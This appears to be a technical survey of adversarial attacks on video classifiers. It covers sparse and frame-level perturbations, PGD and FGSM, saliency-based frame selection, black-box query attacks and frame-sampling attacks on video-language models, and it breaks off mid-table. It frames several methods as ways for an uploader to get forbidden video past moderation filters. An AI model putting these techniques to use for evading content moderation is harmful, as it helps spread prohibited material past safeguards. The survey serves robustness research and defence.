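# Adversarial attacks on video classifiers: sparse, frame-level, border and masked perturbations

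## What a video classifier sees and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a video classifier is a deliberate change to a video that makes the classifier give it the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "archery" or "playing violin". *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a software benchmark for attacks and defences on video, lists content moderation, sports analytics, medical video analysis and recommendation among the uses of such models. Research on adversarial attacks began with still images in 2013 and reached video in 2018. Wei, Zhu and Su, in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018), believed they were the first to attack video models. An attacker working on a video can choose which frames to change as well as which pixels, and because the network merges the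 frames into one answer, changing a single frame can alter the label of the whole clip.

### The clip as an array

A frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A clip X is an array of T frames, each with height H, width W and C = 3 colour channels, so it contains T × H × W × C numbers. C3D, an early video network that several papers attacked, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 602,112 numbers. The classifier, written F, turns the array into one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

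In the pipeline of Plinskiy and colleagues, the software produces this array by decoding the video file, sampling frames to form clips, resizing and cropping them, and normalising the colours. It then runs the network on each clip and combines the clip scores into one label for the video. An attacker gains nothing by changing pixels that sampling or cropping discards. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018) computed its attacks mainly on stacks of 11 consecutive frames, but the label of a full video comes from an average over many such stacks, so a success rate measured on clips may not hold for whole videos.

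### How classifiers combine frames

One of the four main designs joins a convolutional network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over an image, to a recurrent network (RNN), which reads a sequence one step at a time. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, ran a CNN on each frame and fed the result x to a recurrent layer with a hidden state h. In the simplest recurrent layer the state at frame t is

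hₜ = g(Wₓₕ xₜ + Wₕₕ hₜ₋₁ + bₕ),

where the W terms are learned weights, b is a learned offset and g is a fixed non-linear function. Their model used a more elaborate layer, the LSTM, whose gates control what the state keeps and what it drops, and then averaged the label probabilities over all frames. A change to the first frame enters the first state and, through the recurrence, can affect every later one. It cannot travel backwards. Wei and colleagues picked this design as their main target because they wanted to watch a perturbation spread forward in time.

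In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman's *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* separated appearance from motion by using two CNNs. The spatial stream receives single frames. The temporal stream receives optical flow, which records how far the content at each pixel moves horizontally and vertically between one frame and the next. Ten flow fields make a stack of 20 channels, and the system fuses the class scores of the two streams. An attacker needs gradients that reach the original pixels, which standard flow algorithms do not readily provide. Inkawhich and colleagues instead estimated flow with a neural network, FlowNet 2.0, which made the whole chain from frames to label differentiable. Each frame except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, the one before it and the one after.

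3D convolution uses filters that span several frames as well as an area of each frame. C3D's filters cover three pixels by three pixels by three frames, so its first layer combines only neighbouring frames and deeper layers combine longer stretches. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built I3D, a much deeper network of this type, by "inflating" an image classifier, which meant repeating each N × N filter N times along the time axis and dividing its weights by N. They report that an early layer of I3D responds to 7 frames and a late one to 99. Most of the attacks in the following sections were run against 3D convolutional networks.

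*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a video transformer that uses no convolution. The model cuts each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector called a token. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels yield 196 tokens per frame, or 1,568 in total. Each attention layer updates each token with a weighted average of other tokens, giving larger weights to those that match it better. Attention over the full clip takes 1,569 comparisons per token, including one with an extra token that the model uses to predict the label. The variant that worked best takes 206, because it compares each token first with those at the same place in other frames and then with those in its own frame. In both variants, information from any frame can reach any other within one block of the network.

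A TimeSformer with no attention across time scored 76.9% on the Kinetics-400 dataset, against 78.0% for the best variant. On Something-Something-V2, where movement over time matters more, it scored 36.6% against 59.5%. The appearance of single frames is therefore nearly enough to determine the label on some datasets but not on others, which matters for attacks that change few frames.

These designs now have many successors. Plinskiy and colleagues cover 30 classifiers, from C3D to transformers and multimodal models such as InternVideo2. They suggest that how a network aggregates evidence over time matters more for robustness than whether it is a CNN or a transformer, although they compared finished models rather than varying only the aggregation. Attacks have also been tried on newer kinds of model. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested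 language models that accept video, most of which lost accuracy on attacked clips. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examined networks that send each input through only some of their sub-networks.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as the clip X, computed so that the classifier F labels X correctly and X + δ incorrectly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) tested their defence on untargeted attacks because these are harder to defend against.

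Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, and must either send it many queries or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Perturbations also differ in whether they can be reused. A per-clip perturbation is made for one clip, while a universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every clip. Wei and colleagues found one by maximising the average loss over a set of training videos.

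Three norms measure δ. The l0 norm counts the entries that differ from zero, the l2 norm is the ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. For a perturbation of four values, (0, 3, 0, −4), the norms are 2, 5 and 4. The choice of norm determines the kind of attack. An l∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the usual 8/255 in papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1, lets the attacker change all 602,112 numbers of a C3D clip by at most about 3% of their range, so the perturbation is faint but can cover the whole clip. An l0 limit allows only a few changes, but each can be as large as the pixel range permits, which makes the perturbation local and visible.

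### FGSM and PGD

Nearly all the attacks here rest on one idea. Training lowers a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input so as to raise that loss. The gradient of L with respect to the clip gives, for each number in the array, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every number by the full allowance ε:

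δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(X), y)).

If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no perturbation within the l∞ limit could do better. Real networks curve, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δᵢ₊₁ = Π( δᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(X + δᵢ), y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The table shows one step applied to four invented pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

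| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 120 | 64 | 253 | 10 |
| Perturbation so far | +7 | −3 | +2 | −8 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| After the step of size 2 | +9 | −5 | +4 | −6 |
| After projection to ±8 | +8 | −5 | +4 | −6 |
| After keeping the pixel within 0 to 255 | +8 | −5 | +2 | −6 |
| New pixel value | 128 | 59 | 255 | 4 |

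Pixel 1 reaches the limit ε, and pixel 3 reaches the top of the colour range. Earlier steps had darkened pixel 4, but this step brightens it because the sign of its gradient has changed. FGSM could not have made this correction because it takes only one step. The gradients of pixels 2 and 3 differ by a factor of 500, but their steps are the same size because the method uses only the gradient's sign.

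The strength of a PGD attack depends on its step size α. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, ran PGD on a 3D convolutional network with limits ε from 1 to 12 and found that the best α grew linearly with ε, at roughly 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 for ε = 8. Much smaller steps gave a weak attack. With steps of 2ε or more, the loss no longer changed with α, as one would expect, because a step that long moves every value to one end of its allowed range wherever it started. The formula comes from one network and one dataset, so its constants may not carry over. A badly tuned attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, which can affect any robustness figure in this literature.

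### One problem, many masks

The attack families differ mainly in where they permit change. A mask M, an array of zeros and ones with the shape of the clip, expresses this, and every family then becomes a version of one problem:

maximise L(F(X + M ⊙ δ), y) over δ, with M and δ inside the budget.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so wherever M is 0 the clip keeps its original value. If pixel 2 in the table above lay outside the mask, it would stay at 64 throughout. The budget limits the largest change per pixel, the number of frames changed, the share of the frame's area changed, or some combination of these.

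Wei and colleagues used nearly this formulation in 2018, with a mask that switched whole frames on or off. They penalised the size of the perturbation instead of setting a hard limit, so the optimiser balances damage against visibility. Lo and Patel applied a mask within the PGD step, multiplying the signed gradient by M before the update. Their border, rectangle and scattered-pixel attacks each run PGD on a different region.

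| Attack family | Where M is 1 | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the full clip | Every pixel of every frame | Largest change per pixel, often 8/255 |
| Sparse perturbation | Every pixel of a few chosen frames | Number of frames, plus a penalty on size |
| Frame saliency | Whole frames, added one at a time, most sensitive first | Largest change per pixel; the attack stops once the label flips |
| Frame border | A strip along the edges of every frame | Width of the strip, or its share of the area |
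| Masked PGD | A rectangle in each frame | Share of the frame's area |
| Scattered pixels | Randomly chosen pixels in each frame | Number of pixels per frame |

For some rows, the attacker fixes M beforehand and optimises only δ. For others, the attacker must also choose M. One way is to rank frames by saliency, the average size of the loss gradient over a frame's pixels, and fill in the mask step by step. The original rectangle attack, designed for still images, searched for the position with the highest loss, while Lo and Patel chose positions at random to save computation. Researchers have since put more effort into choosing M. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained two cooperating agents, one for space and one for time, to find the sensitive parts of a video.

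Two kinds of attack do not fit this scheme neatly. A flickering attack, as Kinfu and Vidal describe it, adds one uniform colour offset to all pixels of a frame and varies the offset over time. Its mask is 1 everywhere, and the constraint is on the shape of δ instead. The border attack of Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, adds a strip outside the picture, so the mask has to refer to the enlarged frame. They use the same strip for every video and every frame, whereas Lo and Patel computed a new one for each video.

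Budgets of different kinds can't be converted into one another. For example, no formula equates changing a tenth of the frame's area at full strength with changing every pixel by 8/255. Even the same budget can produce different shapes. A tenth of a 112 by 112 pixel frame makes a square patch about 35 pixels wide or a border about 3 pixels thick. A claim that one family of attacks is stronger than another therefore applies only to particular budgets.

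### The datasets

UCF101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 human actions, at 25 frames per second and 7.2 seconds long on average. HMDB51 is smaller, with 51 action classes, and Simonyan and Zisserman had only about 3,700 of its videos for training. The first version of Kinetics has 400 classes with at least 400 clips each. Every clip is about ten seconds long and comes from a different YouTube video. A later version, Kinetics-700, has more than 650,000 videos.

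The founding attack papers used UCF101. Kinfu and Vidal also used it in 2022, with a network pretrained on Kinetics-700. Ramesh Babu and colleagues still used UCF101 and HMDB51 in 2025. Plinskiy and colleagues used only 100 randomly selected videos from Kinetics-400, so small differences between models in their results are weak evidence.

### The uploader

Most of this research assumes an attacker like the one Żołna and colleagues describe, who uploads videos with forbidden content and wants to get them past a video-sharing site's filters without distracting viewers or losing any of the picture. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of a platform for testing attacks and defences, sets rules for the same situation on UCF101. The attacker is the author of the video and prepares the attack offline, clip by clip, before distributing it. Any wrong label counts as success. Because a human at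 most glances at the footage, the rules permit both faint changes and visible patches that arouse no suspicion. This allows borders and rectangles as well as near-invisible noise.

Attacking a live stream is harder than attacking an uploaded video, because an uploader has the finished file and as much time as the computation takes. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an intruder who adds perturbations to surveillance footage on its way to the classifier. The intruder cannot know what the camera will record next, so the perturbation must be universal, meaning that it works on footage the intruder hasn't seen. It must also work from any starting frame, because the intruder doesn't know where the classifier will cut the stream into clips. Li and colleagues also wanted the perturbation to leave the labels of all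 non-targeted actions unchanged, since a sudden run of odd labels would reveal the attack.

The experiments only loosely match the situation of an uploader trying to pass a filter, for two reasons. First, they assume white-box access, but a video site does not publish its filter's weights or how it samples frames. Żołna and colleagues call the assumption realistic because an attacker can build a substitute model and transfer the attack from it. Transfer often works, but how often depends on the two models, so white-box figures are better read as the worst case for the defender. Second, an untargeted attack succeeds if the network classifies one swimming stroke as another, whereas the uploader needs the label to leave the forbidden group. Experiments on action classes can show that altering a few frames or adding a thin border changes a classifier's label, but UCF101 has no forbidden classes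 with which to test whether the new label would have let the video through.

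## Sparse perturbations: optimising over a few frames

An uploader who alters only a few frames leaves most of the video unchanged and needs less computation. The 2018 attack of Wei and colleagues penalises every altered frame, so the optimiser keeps only the changes that disrupt the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The l2,1 penalty

In the notation of the previous section, the attack solves

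minimise λ · ‖M ⊙ δ‖₂,₁ − L(F(X + M ⊙ δ), y) over δ.

The second term has a minus sign, so lowering it raises the classifier's loss. The constant λ sets how much the loss must rise to justify each unit of perturbation. Wei and colleagues use the loss log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. This loss is never above zero and levels off as p approaches zero. Once the attack has succeeded, the first term therefore dominates, and further optimisation mainly shrinks the perturbation.

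The l2,1 norm takes the ordinary length of the perturbation within each frame and adds up these lengths:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂.

The table compares it with the l2 norm for two invented perturbations of a clip with four frames and two pixel values per frame.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | l2 norm | l2,1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (6, 8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
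| Spread out | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 10 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 |

Both perturbations have the same l2 norm, but the l2,1 norm of the spread-out one is twice as large. In general, spreading a perturbation of fixed l2 norm evenly over k frames multiplies its l2,1 norm by √k, which is about 6.3 for 40 frames.

The gradient of the penalty explains why whole frames go to zero. For any frame with a non-zero perturbation, the gradient of ‖δₜ‖₂ is δₜ divided by its length, which is a vector of length 1. The penalty therefore pulls every altered frame towards zero with the same force λ, however small the perturbation has become. A frame keeps its perturbation only if the classifier's loss pulls the other way at least as hard. With the plain l2 norm, the pull on a frame weakens as its perturbation shrinks. If three frames of the spread-out example keep their length of 5 and the fourth shrinks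 to 0.1, the l2 norm pulls on the fourth with a force of only about 0.01λ, so its perturbation ends up small but not zero.

The same gradient is zero divided by zero when the perturbation is exactly zero, so a computation that starts there returns an undefined value. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues start every entry at 0.0001 and then run Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable. Adam brings the entries on unwanted frames close to zero but not exactly to it, so those frames come out almost clean. To make them exactly clean, the attacker sets the temporal mask M to 0 on those frames beforehand. The penalty and the mask are therefore separate ways to achieve sparsity, and the paper's main figures come from the mask.

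Perturbations can also be penalised by group within a single image. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) groups colour channels and neighbouring pixels, and replaces the sum of lengths with a smooth approximation to the l0 norm. It reports a 100% success rate on image classifiers, but does not apply the method to groups made of video frames.

### Propagation through a recurrent network

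The main target was a CNN followed by a recurrent layer, a network that labels each frame as well as the whole clip. When Wei and colleagues ran the attack without a mask, the perturbation was largest at the start of the clip and fell almost to zero towards the end. In one example, the network labelled a video of a baby crawling as basketball. It also mislabelled the last 20 frames, which the attack had barely changed.

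They call this effect propagation. It occurs because the recurrence carries a perturbed state forward into clean frames. An early change can affect the states for the rest of the clip, while a change to the last frame can affect only the last state. Both changes incur the same penalty, so the optimisation favours the early one.

A further test used the mask to confine the perturbation to the first eight frames, to check that the faint remaining noise was not responsible. The later frames were then exactly clean but still received wrong labels. In one of the four examples shown, the last four frames recovered their correct labels, so the effect can fade.

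Wei and colleagues then compared recurrent layers. They perturbed the first 20 of 40 frames and used the l2 norm, because the l2,1 norm would have made the perturbation sparser within those 20 frames and left less to propagate. In the table, the GRU is a gated layer similar to the LSTM, the vanilla RNN is a simple layer without gates, and the pooling network averages over frames and has no memory. The columns show the network on which they computed the perturbation, and the rows show the network they attacked with it.

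| Attacked network | Computed on vanilla RNN | Computed on LSTM | Computed on GRU | Computed on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

They conclude that long memory helps the perturbation spread, which makes LSTMs and GRUs easier to attack than a vanilla RNN. The difference in white-box fooling rates behind this conclusion is small, 100% against 95.2%. The attack also fooled the pooling network on 87.3% of clips, even though that network has no state through which a perturbation could spread. With half the frames altered, averaging is therefore enough to produce most of the effect, and memory accounts for at most the remainder.

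A later paper, *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021), reports the opposite for the vanilla RNN. In its tests of how attacks on seven frames transfer between recurrent networks, it describes the vanilla RNN as the easiest to fool and attributes this to the network's low accuracy on clean videos. The row and column labels of the paper's table contradict this description, so the figures are hard to use. Overall, there is good evidence that perturbations propagate, but only weak evidence for any ranking of the recurrent layers.

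### Fewer frames, larger changes

The 2018 paper's main result is a trade-off on 40-frame UCF101 clips, where the mask allowed changes only to the first few frames.

| Frames changed | Share of clean frames | Fooling rate | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 90% | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

A larger perturbation can make up for perturbing fewer frames, but only up to a point. Going from 40 frames to eight doesn't lower the fooling rate, but the mean perturbation becomes almost nine times as large. With one frame it is 28 times as large, and the attack still fails on four clips in ten.

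The paper does not state whether the mean covers the whole clip or only the altered frames, but the second is more likely. If 1.93 were an average over 40 frames, the single altered frame would differ from the original by about 77 of 255 colour levels per pixel, yet Wei and colleagues describe that frame as indistinguishable from the clean one. If the mean covers only the altered frames, even the largest perturbation in the table is faint.

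Computing time falls with the number of frames. One iteration took 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one, so an attacker can save time by computing a perturbation on a shortened clip and pasting the altered frames back into the full video. Wei and colleagues' universal perturbation fooled the network on 95.2% of unseen test videos.

All of these figures depend on which frames are altered. The first frames are the obvious choice for a network that processes frames in order, but a 3D convolutional network does not. Mu and colleagues ran the l2,1 attack on the first frame alone and fooled their own CNN with an LSTM on 52.8% of UCF101 clips, close to the original 59.7%. On I3D the same attack reached only 10.1%.

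### Choosing frames with the gradient

One remedy is to use the network's gradients to choose which frames to alter. *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) computes the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the network's internal feature maps and sums it for each frame to give that frame's weight. It then selects frames in descending order of weight until they hold 30% of the total, or 40% for targeted attacks, so the number of altered frames varies from clip to clip. The selection takes a single pass through the network. The next section covers a similar method, which ranks frames by the gradient at the pixels.

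They also changed the objective. While the network still gives the right label, their attack maximises the loss and ignores the size of the perturbation. Once the label flips, the attack minimises the size of the perturbation and ignores the loss, and it switches back if the right label returns.

The attack that chooses frames by gradient and the l2,1 attack on fixed frames both fooled C3D on every UCF101 clip tested, with 16 frames per clip and up to 500 iterations. The gradient-based attack needed 114 iterations on average, compared with 144 for the fixed frames, and its mean perturbation was 28% smaller. A third method chose the frames that differ most from the ones before them, as video-processing software does to find key frames. It took 163 iterations, more than the fixed frames, so the label evidently does not depend on the frames with the most visible movement.

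For targeted attacks on C3D, the saving in iterations shrank to about 5%. Xu and colleagues explain that these attacks run longer, and that the growing perturbation changes which frames matter, but the frames are selected only at the start.

### DeepSAVA: searching for the frame and warping it

DeepSAVA, an attack by Mu and colleagues, uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the frame to perturb. This method is designed for problems in which each trial takes a lot of computation. It uses a statistical model of past trials to predict which option is most likely to improve on the best result so far.

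1. The search proposes a mask, for instance one that opens frame 17.
2. Adam computes the best perturbation it can find for that frame.
3. The resulting loss goes back into the statistical model, which proposes the next mask.

DeepSAVA's perturbation combines ordinary noise with a displacement field, which shifts every pixel of the frame by a small distance, much as a shaking camera would. Such a shift produces a large l2 norm even when a viewer hardly notices it, so DeepSAVA penalises a drop in the structural similarity index (SSIM) rather than a large norm. SSIM compares small areas of two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical.

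Mu and colleagues tested the attack on 200 UCF101 videos of 40 frames each, altering one frame per video and running at most 100 iterations. Inception-v3 in the table is an image network that they applied to video.

| Attack on one frame | CNN with LSTM | Inception-v3 | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, first frame | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.1% |
| Warping only, first frame | 55.3% | 63.9% | 30.0% |
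| Noise and warping, first frame | 56.2% | 68.9% | 47.6% |
| Noise and warping, chosen frame | 57.2% | 70.4% | 99.9% |

On I3D the choice of frame more than doubles the fooling rate, and on HMDB51 the result was again 99.9%. On the recurrent network the choice hardly matters, because the search usually returned an early frame anyway. Mu and colleagues also tried every frame of 100 videos in turn, which took 70 seconds per video instead of 16 and gave the same fooling rates on all three networks. The search was therefore not missing frames that would have worked, and for about 44% of the clips no single frame was enough to fool the recurrent network under this budget.

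It is less clear why the first frame is such a poor choice on I3D. Mu and colleagues suggest that I3D relies on the structure of the whole video, which makes some frames more important than others. Another possible factor is that fewer filter positions cover the first frame because it is at the edge of the clip.

The table has no row for noise alone on a chosen frame, so it doesn't show how much the l2,1 attack would gain from better frame selection alone. The 99.9% success rate from one frame also depends on how much the attacker may distort that frame. When Mu and colleagues fixed the limit at an SSIM of 0.96, DeepSAVA fooled I3D on 96.2% of clips, and at the stricter 0.98 on 35.4%. The l2,1 attack reached 10.1% and 8.1% under the same limits. Limits based on the l2,1 norm favour the older attack, but DeepSAVA stayed ahead there too, with 88.6% against 40.5% at the tighter setting.

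### SVASTIN: a small norm without a frame count

*SVASTIN* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) generates the adversarial video with a second neural network, which is invertible, so its inputs can be recovered exactly from its outputs. The network takes the clean clip and a learned array that carries features of the target class, exchanges information between them, and outputs the adversarial clip and a residual that holds whatever it removed. This exchange follows a wavelet transform, which splits the clip into slow and rapid variations over space and time. One penalty steers the changes towards the rapid variations, which are harder to see, and another is the l2,1 norm.

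To succeed in these tests, an attack had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label with more than 90% confidence. SVASTIN, DeepSAVA and the l2,1 attack each succeeded on all 400 Kinetics-400 clips against MViT, a video transformer, so sparse attacks can fool a transformer as well as recurrent and convolutional networks. SVASTIN's perturbations had the smallest l2,1 norm, at 0.58, compared with 4.67 for the l2,1 attack and 12.83 for DeepSAVA. But against SlowFast, a convolutional network, SVASTIN succeeded on 91 of 101 UCF101 clips, while the l2,1 attack succeeded on 95.

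Pan and colleagues call the attack sparse based on its l2,1 norm, but they do not report how many frames it alters. A low l2,1 norm can result from altering a few frames or from changing every frame very slightly. Their results are therefore good evidence that the changes are hard to see, but weak evidence that the attack alters only a few frames.

### Black-box attacks and the cost of queries

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different clips to the classifier and comparing its outputs. The number of queries grows with the number of values to adjust, so altering fewer frames should require fewer queries. But finding those frames also takes queries, and in the earliest attempt it sometimes took at least as many as it saved.

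*Heuristic Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who sees only the top label and its probability. The attack starts from a video of another class and uses the difference between that video and the clean one as its initial direction. It then removes the difference from one frame at a time. If the classifier still gives the wrong label with high probability, the frame is unimportant to the attack and becomes a candidate to leave clean. The attack also restricts changes to the visually prominent regions of each frame, and finally refines the direction with estimated gradients.

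Against C3D on UCF101, the version that selected only frames needed a median of 16,292 queries, compared with 17,998 for a dense attack that altered every frame. Against a CNN with an LSTM, frame selection raised the median from 12,360 to 14,714. Most of the benefit came from restricting the regions, which lowered the median to 12,940 for C3D and 8,422 for the CNN with an LSTM. In targeted attacks, the search for frames alone took about 40% of the queries. The frame-only version was also not very sparse, altering about 13 of 16 frames on C3D.

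Two groups replaced this fixed procedure with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which choices lead to good results. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020) uses an agent that takes a description of each frame as input and gives the frame a probability of selection. The reward is higher when the attack succeeds with a small perturbation and few queries, so the choice of frames depends on how the attack is going. *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) uses an agent that removes frames one by one. Its reward is 1 if the wrong label remains, 0 if the right label returns, and −1 if it chooses the same frame twice.

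The table gives the untargeted results against C3D on UCF101. "Heuristic" is the attack of Wei, Chen and colleagues.

| Experiment | Attack | Queries | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Chen and colleagues (median) | Dense | 17,998 | 100% |
| | Heuristic, frames and regions | 12,940 | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues (mean, at most 30,000) | Dense | 15,076 | 74% |
| | Heuristic | 13,610 | 79% |
| | Learned selection | 9,402 | 86% |
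| Wang and colleagues (mean) | Dense | 54,314 | 100% |
| | Heuristic | 49,649 | 100% |
| | Dense, sign of the gradient only | 13,306 | 100% |
| | Learned selection, sign only | 4,173 | 100% |

Figures are comparable only within an experiment, because the experiments used different stopping rules and averages. In the last experiment, much of the improvement came from estimating only the sign of each gradient, which cut the dense attack's queries by a factor of four. Sparsity in frames and regions together then cut them by a further factor of three. The query count excludes about 17,600 queries used to train the agent. On the four combinations of network and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, an attacker would save that many queries after roughly two to eleven videos.

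Learned selection does not always reduce the number of queries. On HMDB51, Yan and colleagues' attack needed 24,949 queries against C3D, twice as many as the heuristic attack, but fooled it on 98% of clips rather than 78%. Their targeted attacks succeeded on only 32% to 41% of clips within 60,000 queries, while neither older method succeeded at all. Perturbing fewer frames also lowered the success rate in the black-box setting. In a test on only ten videos, making the agent leave 70% of frames clean instead of 30% reduced the untargeted fooling rate from 100% to 60% and the targeted rate from 60% to zero.

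The choice of frames remained an open problem in 2025. *TenAd* (2025), which presents a black-box attack with a low-rank perturbation (one built from a few simple patterns), describes selecting key frames as critical to the success of sparse attacks. According to the summary in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), the 2023 attack AstFocus searches for key frames and regions at the same time.

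### Models that sample a few frames

The experiments above attacked clips that the network always read in full, but language models that accept video usually read only some of the frames. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) describes the selection as a rule that picks K frames out of T. The rule may space them evenly or choose them according to the user's question.

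Suppose a model takes 8 evenly spaced frames from a UCF101 video of average length, about 180 frames. An attacker who knows the rule can alter exactly those eight. The perturbation is sparse, covering only 4% of the video, but it affects every frame the model receives. An attacker who does not know the rule and alters one random frame has a 4% chance that the model receives it. With 20 random frames, the chance that the model receives at least one is 62%, but on average it receives fewer than one. If the frame selection depends on the question, the attacker can't work out which frames the model will receive from the video alone.

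*CAVALRY-V* (2025), an attack on such models, warns that altering only specific frames may fail when models sample frames differently, and it computes a perturbation for every frame. Sampling also allows an attack that needs no perturbation. The attacker inserts a harmful segment into a harmless video and succeeds if few or none of the sampled frames fall within that segment. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* treats this as a way for an uploader to get past video moderation.

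The frames that do reach the model may also affect its output less than they would in a classifier. *VidDoS* (2026) reports that earlier attacks had a negligible effect on video-language models. It attributes this to how these models merge information across frames, which filters out diffuse noise that differs from frame to frame. Its own attack uses a universal patch instead. However, that attack aims to waste computing power by making the model produce extremely long answers, and an attack that fails at this might still cause a wrong label.

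## Frame saliency and single-frame attacks

An attacker with access to the gradients can rank the frames of a clip by how strongly each one affects the loss, then alter the top-ranked frame first. Inkawhich and colleagues introduced this ranking in 2018 for a classifier that takes optical flow as input. Two later attacks don't use the ranking. One alters the frame at the same position in every clip, and the other adds new frames without changing the original ones.

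### Gradients through optical flow

In 2018, Inkawhich and colleagues used FGSM to attack the temporal stream of a two-stream network, which takes optical flow as input. Someone uploading a video can alter its frames but not the flow fields directly, so they computed the gradient through FlowNet 2.0 as well as through the classifier.

Number the 11 frames x₁ to x₁₁, and let vₙ be the flow field between frames xₙ and xₙ₊₁. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for a frame inside the stack is

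∂L/∂xₙ = (∂L/∂vₙ₋₁)(∂vₙ₋₁/∂xₙ) + (∂L/∂vₙ)(∂vₙ/∂xₙ).

The ∂L/∂v factors come from the classifier and the ∂v/∂x factors from FlowNet 2.0. The first frame lacks the vₙ₋₁ term, and the last frame lacks the vₙ term. Altering any other frame changes four of the classifier's 20 input channels.

They attacked only the temporal stream because it had scored 83.7% in the original two-stream work, compared with 73.0% for the spatial stream. They reasoned that an attack on the stronger stream compromises the whole system, but they did not test the fused system.

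### One-shot, iterative and refreshed attacks

The one-shot attack alters all 11 frames in the stack with a single FGSM step. "One-shot" refers to the single gradient computation, not to a single frame.

The iterative saliency attack uses the same step but applies it to one frame at a time. It ranks the frames by saliency, which for a frame of height H and width W is

Sₙ = (1/HW) · Σₕ Σ_w |∂L/∂xₙ[h, w]|.

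The attack then runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient for every frame, and from it every frame's saliency.
2. Apply the FGSM step of size ε to the most salient frame that is still clean.
3. Run the classifier. If the label is wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The attack fails if the label is still correct after it has altered all 11 frames. The version with refreshed gradients goes back to step 1 instead of step 2, recomputing the gradients and ranking for the partly altered stack. It is not allowed to alter the same frame twice, which keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Refreshing takes one backward pass per altered frame, whereas the other two attacks need only one in total.

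An iterative attack that perturbs every frame without refreshing the gradient ends with the same perturbation as the one-shot attack. It therefore fools at least as many stacks, and the extra ones are those fooled by part of the perturbation but not by all of it.

### Results on 11-frame stacks

Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attacks on UCF101 videos at 12 frames per second, so a stack lasts just under a second. The limit ε is presumably a fraction of the colour range, so 0.005 is a little over one of 255 levels and 0.035 is about nine. The table shows the accuracy on stacks and, in brackets, the average number of frames altered in successful attacks.

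| ε | One-shot | Iterative saliency | Refreshed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
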